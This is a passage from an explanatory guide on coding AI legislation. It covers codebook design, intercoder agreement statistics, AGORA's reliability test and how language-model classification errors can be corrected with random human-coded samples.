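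The two schemes answer different questions about the law.

| Question | CAP | AGORA |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all bills concern health insurance? | Yes | No, because it covers only AI |
| Has attention to health insurance risen since the 1990s? | Yes, if a team has coded the earlier years | No |
| How many AI laws address bias in health care? | Only with a search and further reading | Yes, among the documents collected |
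| How many AI laws provide for evaluation? | No | Yes |
| How strict are those evaluation duties? | No | No |

AGORA's definition of evaluation covers both "requiring" and "encouraging" it, so a law that recommends an audit gets the same code as one that requires an audit every year. A team that wants to measure the burden on insurers would need another code for whether a provision is binding.

A new AI project could combine the two approaches by giving each law one code for its main policy area and any number of codes for its AI content. The main code would allow comparison with decades of CAP data, and the AI codes would record what the law does about AI. Adding the main code would take coders little extra time once they had read the law.

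### What a codebook entry needs

A code's name alone is a poor guide to what it covers. The Comparative Agendas Project's master list includes a code called "Conservation" under the environment, but its description is blank. The list has another "Conservation" code under energy, and the description of the recycling code also includes resource conservation. A coder therefore has little basis for choosing a code for a bill on saving water. A name can also contradict its definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory's documentation for AGORA lists a field called "Primarily applies to the public sector" but defines it as true for documents that apply mainly to the private sector or civil society.

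A definition states the test that an item must pass. The American team added a rule of this kind to most subtopics only in 2019. Below each rule, the codebook lists examples, which serve as inclusions, and often a "see also" line with exclusions and the codes to use for them. The entry for fisheries, for instance, includes fishing quotas and fish farming. It excludes the safety of fishing boats, which is coded under maritime transport, and international fishing agreements, which are coded under international affairs. Exclusions are most useful when they name the right code, because the coder then knows where to put the item.

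Example text in a codebook shows annotators how literally to take a definition. AGORA's team defines harm to physical health as death, injury or a shorter life. Its example is a rule that a medical device for detecting lesions must pass clinical tests, including an evaluation of "all adverse events". The rule doesn't mention death or injury, so annotators learn that a clear implication is enough. On that reading, SB 1120 would get the code for harm to physical health.

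Examples can also show that a code is broader than its name. The example for "evaluation" is a requirement that the US Secretary of Defense set performance metrics for bringing AI into military platforms and processes. Those metrics may measure how fast the armed forces adopt AI, not whether the AI is safe. Counting every law coded "evaluation" as one that requires safety tests would therefore give too high a figure.

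AGORA's entries also list keywords that may signal a code. These keywords help annotators find relevant passages, but annotators still have to judge whether the code applies. The keywords for physical harm, for example, include "disease" and "health outcome", which could appear in almost any law on medical AI, including one about billing.

Listing borderline cases in a codebook preserves decisions on questions the definition leaves open, so that coders do not have to argue about them again. AGORA's team keeps past questions and answers in a searchable file for all its annotators. Such a file becomes more important as the group grows. The Emerging Technology Observatory has announced that teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University will join the work on the archive. Decisions that affect many laws should move from the file into the codebook, where outside users can see them.

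This invented entry puts the parts together for a code that would capture SB 1120's main rule.

| Part | Invented entry: "Human decision required" |
|---|---|
| Definition | The law forbids AI to make a particular decision about a person, or reserves that decision for a human |
| Inclusions | Refusing medical treatment; dismissing an employee |
| Exclusions | Duties only to disclose the use of AI (use "Disclosure"); duties only to test it (use "Evaluation") |
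| Example text | The software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" |
| Borderline case | The law lets people appeal to a human after an automated decision. Leave it out, because the decision stands unless someone appeals |
| Version history | 1.0, January: first version. 1.1, June: appeals left out; team rechecked all 30 laws with this code |

With a version history, users can check whether a change in the totals could come from a change in the rules. AGORA's team developed its codes for governance strategies over the first several months of annotation. Unless someone rechecked the earliest documents, those documents may lack codes that the team added later, and the strategies would seem to become more common over time. A version history should therefore record each change to a definition and which older items the team recoded.

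The American team's codebook shows both good and bad practice. It lists the changes made in 2014 and 2019, and it keeps a code that the team is phasing out, with a note not to use it for new items. Users can ask for older versions of the data, though these do not receive later corrections. But according to the 2019 list, the team moved abortion items from the privacy code to the gender discrimination code, while the privacy entry still gives abortion rights as an example. A new coder who followed that entry would put the next abortion bill under privacy, and attention to abortion, as measured by the gender discrimination code, would seem to fall.

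## Testing whether coders agree

Even with a good codebook, two people may code the same law differently. To find out how often this happens, a team has two coders code the same documents separately and then compares their codes. The team usually summarizes the comparison in a single statistic, and the same coding can look poor or excellent depending on which statistic the team chooses. This matters especially for AI laws, because many codes apply to only a few of them.

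### Five measures of agreement

For a yes-or-no code, each document falls into one of four groups: both coders apply the code, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The number of documents in each group is enough to calculate all the common agreement statistics.

Percent agreement is the share of documents on which the two coders made the same decision. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter by the statistician Kilem Gwet, explains the usual objection to it. Coders who are unsure and simply pick an answer will still agree some of the time, and that agreement is no evidence that they understand the codebook. Other statistics therefore try to subtract the agreement that luck would produce:

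coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agreed only as often as expected by chance. The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance agreement. In the table, pA and pB are the shares of documents to which coders A and B apply the code, and p is the average of pA and pB.

| Measure | Chance agreement on a yes-or-no code | Assumption about guessing |
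|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0 | Coders never agree by luck |
| Cohen's kappa | pA × pB + (1 − pA) × (1 − pB) | Each coder guesses "yes" at their own usual rate |
| Krippendorff's alpha | p² + (1 − p)², with a small-sample correction | Both coders guess "yes" at the same pooled rate |
| Guilford's G | 1/2 | Coders toss a coin |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2 × p × (1 − p) | Coders toss a coin, but only for some documents |

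*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Apart from the correction, this is equivalent to the formula above. Alpha can handle more than two coders and documents that some coders skipped, which makes it convenient for large teams.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) bases AC1 on the assumption that coders classify a document correctly when they are certain and guess at random when they are not. Nobody can observe which decisions were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly coders use the two answers. If coders say "yes" to half of the documents, the estimated share is 100%. If they say "yes" to 5%, it is 19% (4 × 0.05 × 0.95). Half of those guesses would produce agreement by luck, so the estimated chance agreement is 9.5%.

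### One rare code, five results

In an invented example, two coders check 100 instruments for a rare code, such as a ban on AI in a particular decision. Both apply it to the same 2 instruments, each also applies it to 3 that the other does not, and neither applies it to the remaining 92.

| Invented example | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | – | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 90.5% | 0.37 |
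| Krippendorff's alpha | 90.5% | 0.37 |
| Guilford's G | 50% | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 9.5% | 0.93 |

The observed agreement is 94% in every row, so the coefficients differ only because they estimate chance agreement differently. Each coder applies the code to 5% of the instruments. If they did so at random, both would leave it out about 90% of the time, and kappa treats all of that as chance agreement. This leaves only 9.5 percentage points above chance, of which the coders achieved 3.5. AC1 instead assumes that the coders were mostly certain, because they nearly always say "no", and so counts little of their agreement as chance.

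Two coders who each applied the code at random to 5% of the instruments would have an expected kappa of 0, a G of 0.81 and an AC1 of about 0.90. A high G or AC1 on a rare code is therefore weak evidence that coders can recognise it. Menzner and Leidner (2026) make the same point about both measures in *Multi-Label Agreement*, but add that this result comes from the model behind each statistic and doesn't show which statistic is correct.

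Suppose instead that the second coder forgot the code existed and never applied it, while the first still applied it to 5 instruments. Percent agreement would rise to 95% and AC1 to 0.95, but kappa would fall to 0. In some samples from *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms, one annotator likewise gave the same answer every time, and kappa was exactly 0. The study attributes its low kappas to lopsided data and relies on AC1 and percent agreement to conclude that its annotators were reliable. That may be right, but a coder who always gives the same answer has not shown any ability to tell the cases apart.

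Another useful check covers only the instruments to which at least one coder applied the code. There were 8 of these, and both coders applied it to 2. A related measure, positive agreement, is the share of all the coders' "yes" decisions that were on instruments where both said "yes". The 2 shared instruments account for 4 of the 10 "yes" decisions, so positive agreement is 40%. Anyone who plans to publish a list of the laws with this code would want to know that figure, which percent agreement does not show.

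### The dispute over rare codes

Kappa and alpha dominate research practice, but complaints about them have grown since 2013, according to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024). In a typical example from Gwet's 2008 article, two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of alpha, is slightly below zero. Gwet considers this absurd, since anyone looking at the data would expect high reliability. He argues that pi and kappa go wrong because they estimate chance agreement from all the ratings, as if raters had made every one at random.

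In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested the statistics against a known truth. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest.

The researchers had set the bars' lengths, so they knew which answers were right. Two people guessing between similar bars would both pick the wrong one as often as they both picked the right one, so the number of lucky agreements was about twice the number of shared mistakes. The researchers used the ratings to build 384 test sessions of 100 items each. Percent agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability between sessions, AC1 explained 72%, and kappa and alpha only 31%. On average, AC1 came closest to the true value, while kappa and alpha were more than 30 percentage points too low.

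The gap was widest when 99% of the items were of one kind. True reliability still averaged 0.56, but kappa and alpha averaged about 0.04.

Defenders of kappa reply that a low value on a lopsided sample is a fair warning. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who hold that "it is very difficult to achieve high reliability" when nearly all the subjects are alike. A sample with almost no examples of a code gives coders little chance to show that they can recognise it. In the most lopsided sessions of the bar experiment, raters agreed on 69% of the items, so they disagreed on about 31 in 100, although only one in 100 was of the rare kind. Their answers would have been very little help to someone who needed to find that one item.

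Both sides can be right about the same coders. Suppose that the rare code in the invented example belongs to 2 instruments in 100, and that each coder makes the right decision on 97% of documents, whether or not the code belongs there. If their mistakes are independent, the expected counts nearly match those in the example. On a code that belonged to half of the instruments, the same two people would get a kappa of 0.88 instead of 0.37. Gwet's complaint is that kappa changes even though the coders' accuracy does not. But on the rare code, about three of every five instruments that each coder selects are mistakes, so a count based on their work would be more than twice the true number.

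The better statistic therefore depends on the use. G and AC1 are reasonable for measuring how often coders make the right decision about a document. Kappa, alpha and positive agreement are more informative for someone counting the laws with a rare feature, who needs to know whether the few "yes" decisions are trustworthy. Menzner and Leidner advise teams to choose their main statistic before they see the results, and to report at least one other. Otherwise a team can calculate all of them and publish the most flattering.

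### AGORA's test of its 77 codes

Arnold and colleagues tested AGORA's coding in 2024. They gave 21 instruments to two pairs with no members in common, each made up of an annotator and a validator who reviewed the annotator's work. Each instrument therefore received two complete sets of decisions on all 77 codes. They reported an average G of 0.914 (printed as 91.4), with individual codes between 0.714 and 1, and an average AC1 of 0.83, with individual codes as low as 0.43, and described the agreement as "variable but generally substantial".

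The figures labeled G are probably percent agreement, and those labeled AC1 are probably G. On a yes-or-no code, AC1's estimate of chance agreement is never above one half, so AC1 can't be lower than G. If the lowest G were 0.714, no code could have an AC1 of 0.43. The numbers fit under the corrected labels, since agreement on 15 of 21 instruments is 71.4%, which gives a G of 0.43, and average agreement of 91.4% gives an average G of 0.83. The true average AC1 would then be higher than 0.83, though that would mean little for rare codes.

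With 77 codes, agreement on 91.4% of decisions leaves between six and seven disagreements per instrument. The average AGORA instrument had only about ten codes at the time. If the test instruments were typical, about seven of the ten codes that one pair applied would also appear in the other pair's list. Two pairs who assigned ten codes to each instrument at random would still have agreed on at least 77% of decisions. Correcting for this chance agreement, as kappa does, would give an overall coefficient of 0.63 at most.

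The average also rises with the number of easy decisions in the codebook. Menzner and Leidner compare this to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. Viewers may disagree about those two animals, but they all agree that there is no elephant, and each absent animal added to the checklist raises the average. In AGORA, nobody is likely to apply the transportation code to a law on health insurance. If coders agree on 80% of decisions for ten difficult codes, adding ten codes that they all agree never apply raises the average to 90%, even though agreement on the difficult codes hasn't changed. Reporting agreement separately for each code avoids this problem.

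With 21 instruments, though, the results for single codes are very uncertain. For the code with the lowest agreement (15 of 21), a 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 86%, which corresponds to a G between 0 and 0.72. Perfect scores are uncertain too. A code that applies to 5% of instruments has about a one-in-three chance of applying to none of the 21. Both pairs would then probably leave it off every time and get a perfect score without ever having to recognise it.

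The test compared the pairs' results after validation, which suits AGORA's purpose because users see validated codes. It is a weaker measure of how consistently a single annotator applies the codebook, because discussion between the validator and the annotator had already resolved some disagreements. Comparing the annotators' first decisions would be more useful for finding unclear definitions.

AGORA has also changed since the test. In July 2024, 140 of its 168 fully annotated instruments were US federal laws and regulations or parts of them. The archive is now several times larger, and new teams are due to join. The 2024 figures can't show whether new annotators apply the codes as the original team did, or whether the codes work as well on foreign laws.

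Finally, the test did not cover selection, because all 21 instruments were already in the archive, each admitted by a single screener. How often two screeners would admit the same law is unknown. That rate matters more than agreement on the codes for anyone who uses AGORA to count AI laws.

### Agreement in older projects

Teams in the Comparative Agendas Project typically report that two coders agree on 75 to 90% of items before reconciling their differences. This is lower than AGORA's 91.4% but stronger evidence of reliability, because the coders choose one topic from a long list. If they used 20 topics equally often, they would agree by chance only 5% of the time, so agreement of 75 to 90% would give a kappa of about 0.74 to 0.89. Percent agreement is comparable only between projects whose coders face a similar choice.

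The phrase "before they reconcile" is also important, because coders who have settled every difference agree on 100% of items by definition.

The Manifesto Project, which codes the election programmes of political parties, faced a much harsher test. Its coders divide each programme into short statements and assign each statement to one of 56 categories. Researchers often calculate a left–right score by subtracting the share of statements in left-wing categories from the share in right-wing ones. The project relied on a single coder for nearly every programme.

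Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, had trained coders work on sample programmes for which the project had its own reference coding. They measured how often the coders agreed with each other and which mistakes the coders made compared with the reference. Agreement was well below the level researchers usually ask for, and it varied widely between categories. The article calls misclassification a serious and systemic problem and recommends a much simpler set of categories.

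Confusing two right-wing categories doesn't change a party's left–right score, but confusing a right-wing category with a left-wing one does. Suppose 60% of a party's statements are right-wing and 40% left-wing, for a score of +20, and that coders put one statement in five on the wrong side. The measured shares would be 56% and 44%, and the score would fall to +12. A left-wing party's score would also move towards the centre, so the two parties would look more alike than they are. Coding more statements would not fix this, because the error doesn't average out.

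The Manifesto Project responded mainly through training, revising its coding instructions and requiring new coders to pass tests before they started. It did not adopt the simpler scheme, and a later version of its handbook divides some of the categories further. Better training can reduce mistakes in coding new programmes, but it does not correct earlier coding, so users of a long series still need to know how reliable that coding was.

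If coders often confuse binding duties with recommendations, a strict jurisdiction and a lenient one will look more alike in the data than they are in law. An error rate that changes from year to year can also distort trends.

### Why coders who agree can be wrong

The Manifesto Project had a reference coding, but most tests only compare coders with each other. Under the assumptions in Grimmer, King and Superti's *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* (2015), two coders who agree 94% of the time can be right at most 97% of the time on average, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they differ. Agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, since coders can agree perfectly and make the same mistake every time.

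In the invented example, each coder applied the rare code to 5 instruments in 100. One explanation, given earlier, is that the code truly belongs to 2 instruments and the coders are right 97% of the time. The same counts would also result if the code belonged to 12.5 instruments in 100 on average, and the coders never applied it wrongly but each missed 60% of the instruments it belonged to. A count of 5 is two and a half times too high under the first explanation and two and a half times too low under the second. All the agreement statistics use the same four counts, so none of them can distinguish the two explanations.

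Grimmer and colleagues criticise the common practice of revising a codebook until agreement reaches some threshold, often 70 to 80%, and then ignoring the remaining disagreement. They show that this is safe only when agreement is near-perfect. In one of their examples, 70% of documents truly belong to a category. One coder is right 80% of the time and puts 62% of documents there, while the other is right 90% of the time and puts 66% there. The average, 64%, is too low, and coding more documents would not bring it closer to 70%.

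If a team knows how accurate a coder is, it can correct the share. When the coder is equally accurate on both kinds of document, the formula is:

true share = (measured share − error rate) / (1 − 2 × error rate)

For the first coder this gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 70%. Teams rarely know the error rate, so Grimmer and colleagues propose calculating a range instead. If they assume only that each coder is right at least 65% of the time on each category, the true share could be between 45% and 98%. If they assume, more optimistically, that the coders are as accurate as their agreement allows, the range narrows to between 70% and 76%. Readers would learn more from a count reported with such a range than from one reported with a statement that the coders passed a threshold.

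Coders can agree with each other and still be wrong if their shared codebook is flawed. For example, two AGORA annotators who followed their instructions strictly would both omit the penalty when coding California's SB 1120, even though it applies to violations of the law's AI rules.

Coders can disagree without either being mistaken. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that some texts allow more than one valid reading, so agreement is not always a precondition for validity.

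Legislators often write vague laws on purpose because they can't agree on more precise wording. If a bill requires "appropriate" oversight of an AI system, one coder may see a duty to involve a human and another may not. A codebook rule can make them agree even though the law remains unclear. An "unclear" option would record the ambiguity, as long as coders don't use it to avoid difficult decisions.

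### A test for AI legislation

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI labels on social media, is a useful model because its coders also worked from a legal definition. The researchers turned the European Commission's guidelines on deepfakes into a codebook and refined it on posts outside their final dataset. They then randomly sampled 500 posts, with equal numbers from four platforms and a fixed share from two types of search term. Three coders independently coded the first 50. Depending on the question, they agreed on 74 to 98% of posts, with an alpha between 0.51 and 0.91. Different pairs of coders then coded the other 450, with 79 to 98% agreement and a kappa between 0.59 and 0.69. The coders discussed their disagreements only afterwards.

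A tracker of AI laws could follow the same steps. The coders should work alone, and at least some of them should have had no part in writing the codebook, because people who wrote it remember decisions they left out of it. The test documents should also be new to the coders. A team that keeps revising its codebook and retesting it on the same laws will eventually get a good result, partly because the coders have learned the answers.

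The sample should have fixed numbers of documents from each jurisdiction and period. In AGORA's 2024 collection, where five in six instruments were US federal, a simple random sample of 120 would have contained about 100 federal instruments and 20 from everywhere else, too few to show whether coders struggle with Chinese regulations or state laws. A team could instead take 30 documents from each of four groups of jurisdictions, 15 from earlier years and 15 from recent ones. It would then report agreement for each group and weight the groups by their size in the full collection to get an overall figure.

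For each code, the team should publish the four counts from before the coders reconciled their answers. Readers can then calculate whichever statistic they prefer, which makes the dispute over kappa and AC1 much less important. The table shows the rare code alongside an invented common one.

| Invented example, 100 instruments | Rare code | Common code |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders apply it | 2 | 40 |
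| Only the first coder applies it | 3 | 5 |
| Only the second coder applies it | 3 | 5 |
| Neither applies it | 92 | 50 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 90% |
| Positive agreement | 40% | 89% |
| Kappa (95% confidence interval) | 0.37 (−0.03 to 0.77) | 0.80 (0.68 to 0.92) |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Percent agreement and AC1 are higher for the rare code, while kappa and positive agreement are higher for the common one. Readers would miss this difference if they saw only one statistic or only an average over the two codes.

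The confidence intervals show how much the results could vary with a different sample of laws. With 100 instruments, the interval for the rare code's kappa runs from no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement. If 1,000 instruments produced the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between about 0.24 and 0.49. Few teams have the resources for two people to code 1,000 laws. As with testing a search, it takes less work to add documents that probably have the rare code, such as those with its keywords, and to weight the results. The team still needs some documents without the keywords, or it will never find the cases that both the keywords and the coders tend to miss.

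Even these intervals are usually too narrow. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, notes that the standard methods allow for chance in the choice of documents but not in the choice of coders. Two unusually careful coders could make a codebook look more reliable than it is. Using more coders in changing pairs, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did for most of their sample, gives a better idea of how a new coder would perform.

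To check validity as well, the team could ask lawyers from each jurisdiction to code part of the sample with full access to the surrounding law. The lawyers' answers, though fallible, would reveal mistakes that the regular coders share. The team could then estimate how often coders apply a code wrongly and how often they miss it, and therefore whether the totals for that code are more likely to be too high or too low. The team could also use the lawyers' answers to test a language model.

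Selection needs its own test, because the coding test only covers documents that someone has already selected. Two screeners should independently judge a mixture of selected and rejected documents without knowing the original decisions. High percent agreement is even less reassuring here than for codes. If 200 of 10,000 bills are about AI, two screeners who disagree on only 1% of the bills disagree on 100, which is half the number that are about AI.

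Most of the effort should go into checking the rejected documents. Suppose a screener admitted 200 of the 10,000 bills and rejected the rest, of which 800 contain AI-related terms and 9,000 do not. A second screener reads 150 of the 9,000 and would have admitted 2. At that rate, the screener would have admitted about 120 of the 9,000, which would raise the count by 60%. Even if the second screener found none, up to about 180 of the 9,000 bills (2%) could still belong in the count. To lower that limit to roughly 30, the team would have to read about 900 of the 9,000 without finding any.

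## Coding legislation with language models

A person could take weeks to read 900 rejected bills and find the few that were missed, while a language model can classify all 10,000 bills in a day or less. A model also makes it easier to change a rule later. If people need half an hour per document, applying one new rule to an archive of 1,000 takes 500 hours, so teams often don't recode older documents. With a model, the team can edit the instructions and rerun the whole archive, so the same version of the rule applies to documents from every year.

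A model that misreads a definition may repeat the mistake throughout the archive, whereas a human coder's misreading affects only the laws that person codes.

### From codebook to prompt

The team first turns each codebook entry into a prompt, the written instructions for the model. A prompt for the invented code "Human decision required" would contain the definition, the exclusions, the example and the rule that a right to appeal doesn't count. The model would have to answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" and quote the sentence in the law that supports its answer. Software can check that the sentence appears in the law, and a person can judge one sentence much faster than a whole act.

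Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, tested which parts of a prompt matter. They had two models sort the titles of congressional bills into the major topics of the Comparative Agendas Project (CAP), with and without topic descriptions, notes on difficult cases and examples. Adding a little context to a bare list of topics improved accuracy the most. Further additions usually helped only slightly, and some reduced accuracy.

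One of the notes concerned bills on abortion, which the models often put under health but CAP's codebook puts under civil rights. Health is a reasonable choice for anyone who hasn't read the codebook, so even a much better model could choose it unless the prompt explains the convention. The test used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so their accuracy scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

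Next, the team runs the prompt on laws that people have already coded and counts the errors separately for each code, language and jurisdiction, because an average can hide a code that fails completely. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which uses a model to find statements about AI in companies' annual reports, compared the model's labels with human labels for 474 passages. For the label "risk", the model found 97% of the relevant passages, and 82% of those it selected were correct. A count based on the model's labels would therefore be about 18% too high. For the label "harm", the model selected 40 passages, all incorrectly.

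Even this test may overstate the model's performance. One person labelled the passages, and the team then reviewed every case where that person and the model disagreed. If both had made the same mistake, the review would not have caught it.

The team then revises the prompt and tests it on a held-out set of coded laws. Ideally, the codes for these laws are unpublished. CAP's coded bills have been online for years, so a model may have seen some of the answers in training. Gunes and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by using survey responses that people had labelled after the models' training data ended.

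If the results are good enough, the team runs the full set. It should record the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the date and the number of documents in each request. It should also keep the model's original answers, because repeating the run may not reproduce them. Gunes and colleagues found that identical requests could produce different labels even at a temperature of zero, the setting that should make output most predictable. The number of titles per request also affected accuracy. In more than half of their set-ups, some larger batch was more accurate than sending one title at a time, but accuracy fell when they sent 1,000 at once.

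### The MIT project's coding of AGORA

The MIT researchers who recoded AGORA used a language model. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which they ran with CSET. According to CSET, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. The current version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, covers more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, which the team copied on 23 March 2026.

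The model scores each document on 24 risks and 14 economic sectors. A score of 1 means no mention, 2 a brief mention and 3 a detailed description of governance measures. Under the scoring guide reproduced in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, a document that sets up an oversight body doesn't count as covering the risk called "governance failure" unless it describes how such oversight might fail.

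The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to overstate risk coverage in documents with governance-related language, which most laws contain. In the pilot, more documents covered governance failure than any other risk, and it remains among the top five in the Initiative's newer results. The ranking may be correct, but the model's bias could also produce it. People could check by reading a random sample of the documents that the model marked for this risk.

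Six documents are too few to test 24 risks. Even if the model matched the reviewers on a given risk in all six documents, its true accuracy on that risk could be as low as about 61%. A rare risk, such as harm from interactions between AI agents, might not appear in any of the six. All six came from US jurisdictions, so the pilot provides no evidence about foreign laws. A systematic validation study is under way, and meanwhile the team uses spot-checks to improve the tool.

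Because AGORA's documents are mostly American, the Initiative also warns that the results do not represent AI governance worldwide. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* addresses this by covering only 684 federal documents, but it still relies on the model's scores. It finds that, for nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention the risk cover it in detail. If the model records brief mentions that aren't there, the true share is higher.

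### Classifiers that learn from examples

The CAP Babel Machine is a free tool that sorts texts in nine languages into CAP's 21 major topics. Sebők, Máté and colleagues (2024, *Leveraging Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Policy Topic Classification*) built it by training multilingual models on texts that CAP's coders had classified. These models learn from examples instead of following written instructions, so a team that changes a coding rule must retrain them on newly coded examples.

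The tool's accuracy varied widely between languages and types of text. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.75 for 24 of 41 combinations and above 0.90 for six. Newer models may do better, but variation would still matter because a researcher comparing two parliaments might have reliable codes for one and poor codes for the other.

In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026), a large language model labels a sample of parliamentary speeches, and a small model trained on those labels classifies more than 8 million speeches from 28 parliaments. This is much cheaper than having the large model classify every speech. The large model agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, but the small model can also learn the large model's mistakes.

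Pham and colleagues studied 1,804 AI bills with topic modelling, an older technique that needs no codebook. Software finds words that tend to occur together, treats each group of words as a topic and estimates how strongly each bill belongs to it. The researchers then grouped the resulting 12 topics by hand into seven clusters. The largest were synthetic content and generative AI, with 542 bills, and AI task forces, with 531. Only 1,759 bills had a strong enough link to any topic, but the cluster totals add up to 2,166 because a bill could be in several clusters.

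Topic modelling gives a quick overview, but shared vocabulary reveals little about what a bill does. The health cluster includes bills that restrict insurers' use of AI and bills that require health care providers to let patients use AI assistants. Its size, like a CAP count, therefore doesn't show whether the bills restrict AI use or promote it.

Pham and colleagues also shortened the 245 longest bills to the passages around their AI keywords, which left an average of 23% of the text. This keeps unrelated material from dominating the topics. Shortening bills this way would be risky for a project that codes penalties, because the penalty may be in a paragraph that doesn't mention AI, as in California's SB 1120.

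The researchers used simple text matching to find copied language. They flagged a bill if at least ten sentences of a model bill (a template for legislators) were at least 80% similar to text in it. Their results largely matched those of a news investigation into state bills that resembled a template reportedly written by the software company Workday. They found one more such bill, in Oklahoma, but missed a Connecticut bill from the investigation because it fell below their threshold. A language model would add little to this task, because text matching takes little compute and gives the same result each time it is run with the same settings.

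A language model could help more with the bills the study left out. Pham and colleagues excluded Puerto Rico's bills, which are generally in Spanish, because their tools handled only English. Current models read Spanish well, but a team would still need to measure the models' errors on Spanish bills separately.

### What people check

Most projects combine machine coding with human checks. Digital Policy Alert, for example, uses automated search, AI analysis and manual checks for the G20 count. Our World in Data's description of the method doesn't give an error rate for any step.

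Checking every code takes more work. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, models proposed codes for individual provisions and researchers verified each one. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies report AI risks, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in two stages. The model first flagged passages as acknowledging an AI risk, then labelled them using the same 24 risks as the MIT project, with supporting quotations. A person reviewed the labels, quotations and original documents before deciding whether the company had acknowledged each risk. This is a good way to catch wrong labels, but a reviewer who starts from the model's labels may never see passages the model rejected in the first stage.

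*Unmitigated?* also reports that the model agreed with human coders more than the coders agreed with each other. Agreement among the coders was modest on some questions, with a kappa as low as 0.43, so exceeding it doesn't show that the model was right.

Another way to save work is to run several models and have people code only the documents on which the models disagree. Gunes and colleagues report that this gave the best results in earlier work by two of them. However, models can make the same mistake, partly because they learn from much of the same text. If two models both put abortion bills under health, no person would see those bills. People should therefore also code a random sample of the documents on which the models agree.

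### How an accurate model can distort a comparison

Suppose a model codes whether laws contain penalties, and 20% of AI laws in each of two countries do. The model works well on country A's laws but misses more penalties in country B, perhaps because B's legislators put them in separate sections.

| Invented example | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that contain penalties | 20% | 20% |
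| Share of these that the model finds | 95% | 70% |
| Share of other laws that it wrongly marks | 2% | 2% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Measured share of laws with penalties | 20.6% | 15.6% |

The model is correct about 95% of the time on average, but its errors make penalties seem about a quarter less common in country B. If the columns were older and newer laws instead of countries, the same errors would create a false decline in penalties.

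A measure of statistical uncertainty that ignores coding errors does not reflect the bias they can cause. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a study in which 90% of the machine labels were correct. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only about 40% of runs, instead of 95%. Averaging the labels of several models does not solve the problem, because the average can be biased too.

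### Correcting the total with a random sample

Egami and colleagues propose a correction called design-based supervised learning. People code a random sample of the documents, and the team uses the differences between their labels and the model's to correct the results for the full set. In its simplest form, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", each document in the sample gets this corrected label:

corrected label = model's label + (human label − model's label) / chance of selection

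Documents outside the human-coded sample keep the model's label. Suppose that country B has 1,000 AI laws. The model labels 156 as containing penalties, but the true number is 200. People code a random sample of 250 laws, so each sampled law represents four. A typical sample would contain 15 laws whose penalties the model missed and 4 that it wrongly labeled as having penalties. These represent 60 and 16 laws in the full set, so the corrected total is 156 + 60 − 16 = 200.

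A real sample would differ by chance, so the corrected total has a margin of error of about 29 laws either way. If the team used only the 250 hand-coded laws, the margin would be about 43, so the model's labels are useful even though their raw total is wrong. In the full method, the team also trains a second model to predict the human label from the first model's label and other facts about the document, which can reduce the margin further.

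The correction works however biased the model is, as long as every document had a known, nonzero chance of being selected for hand-coding. Informal spot-checks don't meet this condition, so they can help improve a tool but can't be used to correct its totals. Checking only the documents that the model marked "yes" doesn't meet it either, because the others have no chance of selection. A team can still sample some groups of documents more heavily if it records the selection probabilities. To compare countries, it needs enough hand-coded laws from each one.

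The method also assumes that the human labels are correct, so the corrected total keeps any mistakes that the coders share.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Two careful teams may choose different models or prompts. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts using several prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

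Conclusions based on the best models' labels differed from those based on human labels about 31% of the time. In those cases, the models' labels showed a difference that the human labels did not, did not show one that the human labels did, or reversed its direction. High accuracy reduced the risk, but on one task, labels with an F1 of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions in 16% of tests.

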